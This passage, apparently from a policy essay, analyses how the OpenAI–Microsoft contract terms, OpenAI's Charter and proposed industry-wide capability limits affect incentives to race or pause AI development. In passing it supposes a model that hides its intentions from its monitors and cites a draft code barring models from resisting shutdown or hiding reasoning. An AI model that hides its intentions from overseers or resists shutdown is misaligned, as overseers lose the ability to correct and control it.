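OpenAI also needed computing power to speed up development. For years Microsoft supplied most of it, but under the clause Microsoft stood to lose rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI built AGI. This gave Microsoft a reason to provide less computing power as OpenAI got close, so the clause could have slowed development as well as hastened it.

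Finally, the clause had to matter compared with the other pressures on OpenAI to keep advancing. A saving of $6 billion a year is large, but Mawson relayed reports that OpenAI's data centre commitments extended to $600 billion by 2030. A company spending that much already has strong reasons to stay ahead of Google and Anthropic, so the AGI clause probably added only a little to the pressure.

The clause gave OpenAI a clearer incentive to declare AGI early than to build it early. Building AGI a year sooner might cost tens of billions of dollars, if it is possible at all, while the board could lower its standard for AGI without spending anything. The expert panel made an early declaration harder, since OpenAI would have had to persuade outsiders. This may have slightly strengthened the incentive to develop more capable systems quickly, because a better system was the surest way to persuade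 the panel.

The April 2026 amendment removed the rewards for reaching AGI sooner from the payment and exclusivity terms. OpenAI no longer has to pay Microsoft for longer if it reaches AGI later. This is probably the amendment's most useful effect for safety, though Amazon's investment may still include an AGI milestone.

### Do fixed dates reward delay?

The fixed dates appear to create the opposite incentive. Microsoft's licence to models and products ends after 2032, and its access to research methods was to end after 2030 at the latest. If OpenAI could hold back a breakthrough until the relevant date had passed, it would not have to share it with Microsoft.

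Delaying a model's release until Microsoft's licence ends rarely makes commercial sense. Suppose OpenAI finishes a model in January 2031 that would earn $50 billion a year, and Microsoft's own use of it would take $10 billion of those annual sales. If OpenAI releases the model immediately, it earns $40 billion a year until the licence ends. If it waits until January 2033, it earns nothing from the model for two years to avoid losing $20 billion to Microsoft, and competitors would probably have something better by then.

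Waiting could be worthwhile only if two years of access gave Microsoft a lasting advantage. Microsoft might distil the model into one of its own and keep selling that model after 2032, if the contract allows it. In this example, the lasting damage would have to exceed $80 billion to justify the wait. Damage that large seems unlikely for an ordinary model but not impossible for one that transformed the industry.

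OpenAI would lose less by delaying work on research methods. If its scientists had a promising idea in November 2030, they could wait until January to start work on it and lose only two months. If they could avoid telling Microsoft about the idea until January, they would not have to wait, though withholding it might breach the contract. OpenAI could also postpone signing a $1 billion sale from December 2030 to January 2031 and save $200 million in revenue share, unless its payments had already reached the cap.

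The fixed dates therefore give OpenAI more reason to keep its work secret and time it around the end of 2030 than to slow its research. This is a poor substitute for caution, because OpenAI could train a dangerous model in 2030, use it internally and release it when the licence ended, whether or not anyone had made it safe.

The dates are also too distant to have much effect now. OpenAI went from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra in about three and a half years, which is less time than remains until the end of 2030. A laboratory that expects progress to continue at that speed would risk a lot by holding back a major advance that long.

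### When OpenAI stops and Microsoft does not

A pause by OpenAI alone would have been more effective under the old contract. Microsoft reportedly could not develop its own AGI, so OpenAI's largest partner could not have continued the work if OpenAI stopped. Since October 2025, Microsoft has been free to develop AGI, even using OpenAI's IP, within the compute thresholds if they still apply.

If OpenAI found that its newest model hides its intentions from the people monitoring it, and stopped all work on more capable models for a year, Microsoft would still have the weights of OpenAI's earlier models and could train them further. It might also have the methods OpenAI was using for its next model. If this help cut Microsoft's lag behind OpenAI from 12 months to 6, Microsoft would match the capabilities of OpenAI's newest model six months into the pause.

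A long pause would also give Microsoft more reason to compete. According to Windows Central, Nadella's reason for not duplicating OpenAI's models was that Microsoft was "essentially funding it" and had the IP rights. That reason holds only while OpenAI keeps producing new models. If OpenAI stopped, Microsoft would have to wait, buy more from another laboratory or do more of the training itself.

Microsoft has been preparing to develop more of its own models. In Windows Central's *Microsoft confirms plan to ditch OpenAI*, Suleyman says that Microsoft must develop models at "the absolute frontier, with gigawatt-scale compute". Microsoft announced MAI-Base-2 two weeks after OpenAI ended its September pause, so it was probably still working on that model while OpenAI's training was stopped. Bishop describes a draft code of conduct for Microsoft's own models that would bar them from resisting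 shutdown or hiding their reasoning, but these rules would not limit how fast Microsoft builds them.

Google and Anthropic also build frontier models and do not need OpenAI's IP to continue. If they continued, the world would reach dangerous capabilities at about the same time whatever Microsoft did. Microsoft's rights matter most if the other leading laboratories have agreed to stop, because Microsoft could then continue alone, with a head start from OpenAI's IP.

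### The promise to stop and assist

OpenAI's 2018 Charter includes a more drastic way to slow the race. OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, according to the Charter text quoted in *Their principles*, a Substack essay. OpenAI was concerned that competition might leave too little time for safety. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

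If Anthropic reached that point and OpenAI kept its promise, the published Microsoft terms would not prevent OpenAI from stopping its own work, but they would complicate helping Anthropic. Before April 2026, giving Anthropic OpenAI's models would probably have breached Microsoft's exclusive licence unless Microsoft agreed. OpenAI could still have published safety research or let its researchers leave to join Anthropic.

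The non-exclusive licence makes it easier for OpenAI to share models, but Microsoft keeps its own rights to them. The Charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with a project it is trying to help. Microsoft never made that commitment, so it could keep using OpenAI's technology to compete with the project.

Anthropic might also be wary of accepting the help. If OpenAI's researchers invented a better training method while working with Anthropic, the method could count as OpenAI's research IP, and Microsoft might have a right to access it through 2030. Anthropic would then be revealing part of its most sensitive project to a competitor. OpenAI could agree in advance that Anthropic would own all the new work, but Microsoft might call that an attempt to evade the licence.

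It is doubtful whether OpenAI still considers itself bound by the promise. On 26 April 2026, the day before the companies announced their amendment, Altman (2026) set out OpenAI's guiding principles in *Our principles* without repeating the promise. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* (Desmarais, 2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for another project. However, Altman did not mention the Charter, so he did not explicitly withdraw the promise.

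He did write that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems "before proceeding further". This commitment is weaker because it has no trigger and includes no promise to stop competing. It is more practical in one way, because OpenAI could pause with its rivals without first deciding that one of them was about to win. Microsoft's licence would also cause fewer difficulties if each laboratory stopped separately and kept its methods to itself.

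### Limits that several laboratories share

By autumn 2026 OpenAI was arguing for a coordinated slowdown. Siddiqui, citing a Bloomberg report, wrote that Altman discussed a voluntary joint pause with rival laboratories at a staff meeting in September. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, proposed such limits in November, with perplexity (how badly a model predicts text) as a shared measure of progress.

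Altman and Brockman developed the idea on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, which would loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Before crossing each limit, a laboratory would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes them as writing that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future.

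The proposal would make a pause cheaper for OpenAI by stopping its competitors at the same point. OpenAI said its own pause in training and evaluation had a competitive cost, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary. For example, if pausing alone would lose OpenAI $5 billion in sales to competitors, pausing alongside them might lose it much less. OpenAI would still lose any sales that depended on the next model being better than the current one.

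Altman and Brockman did not specify where the limits would be or how a laboratory would pass the first check, which would concern how well people can monitor a model. The reinforcement learning that OpenAI paused in August can make a model better at hacking without making it better at predicting text, which is what perplexity measures. A laboratory could therefore stay under a perplexity limit and keep adding dangerous abilities, which is one reason to use other tests as well, as OpenAI proposes.

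Microsoft would need to be part of such an agreement. If OpenAI stopped at a limit that Microsoft had not accepted, Microsoft could take a model just below the limit and train it further, possibly without breaching the contract. OpenAI could prevent this by persuading Microsoft to apply the same limits to anything it builds with OpenAI's IP, but it would have to negotiate that change with Microsoft, because a promise to other laboratories would not bind Microsoft.

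Microsoft's models would be easy to measure, since Suleyman has already published the company's score on OpenAI's perplexity test. But Microsoft is not known to have accepted any limit on its own models, and Nadella welcomed deliberate pacing more than two months before Altman and Brockman made their proposal.
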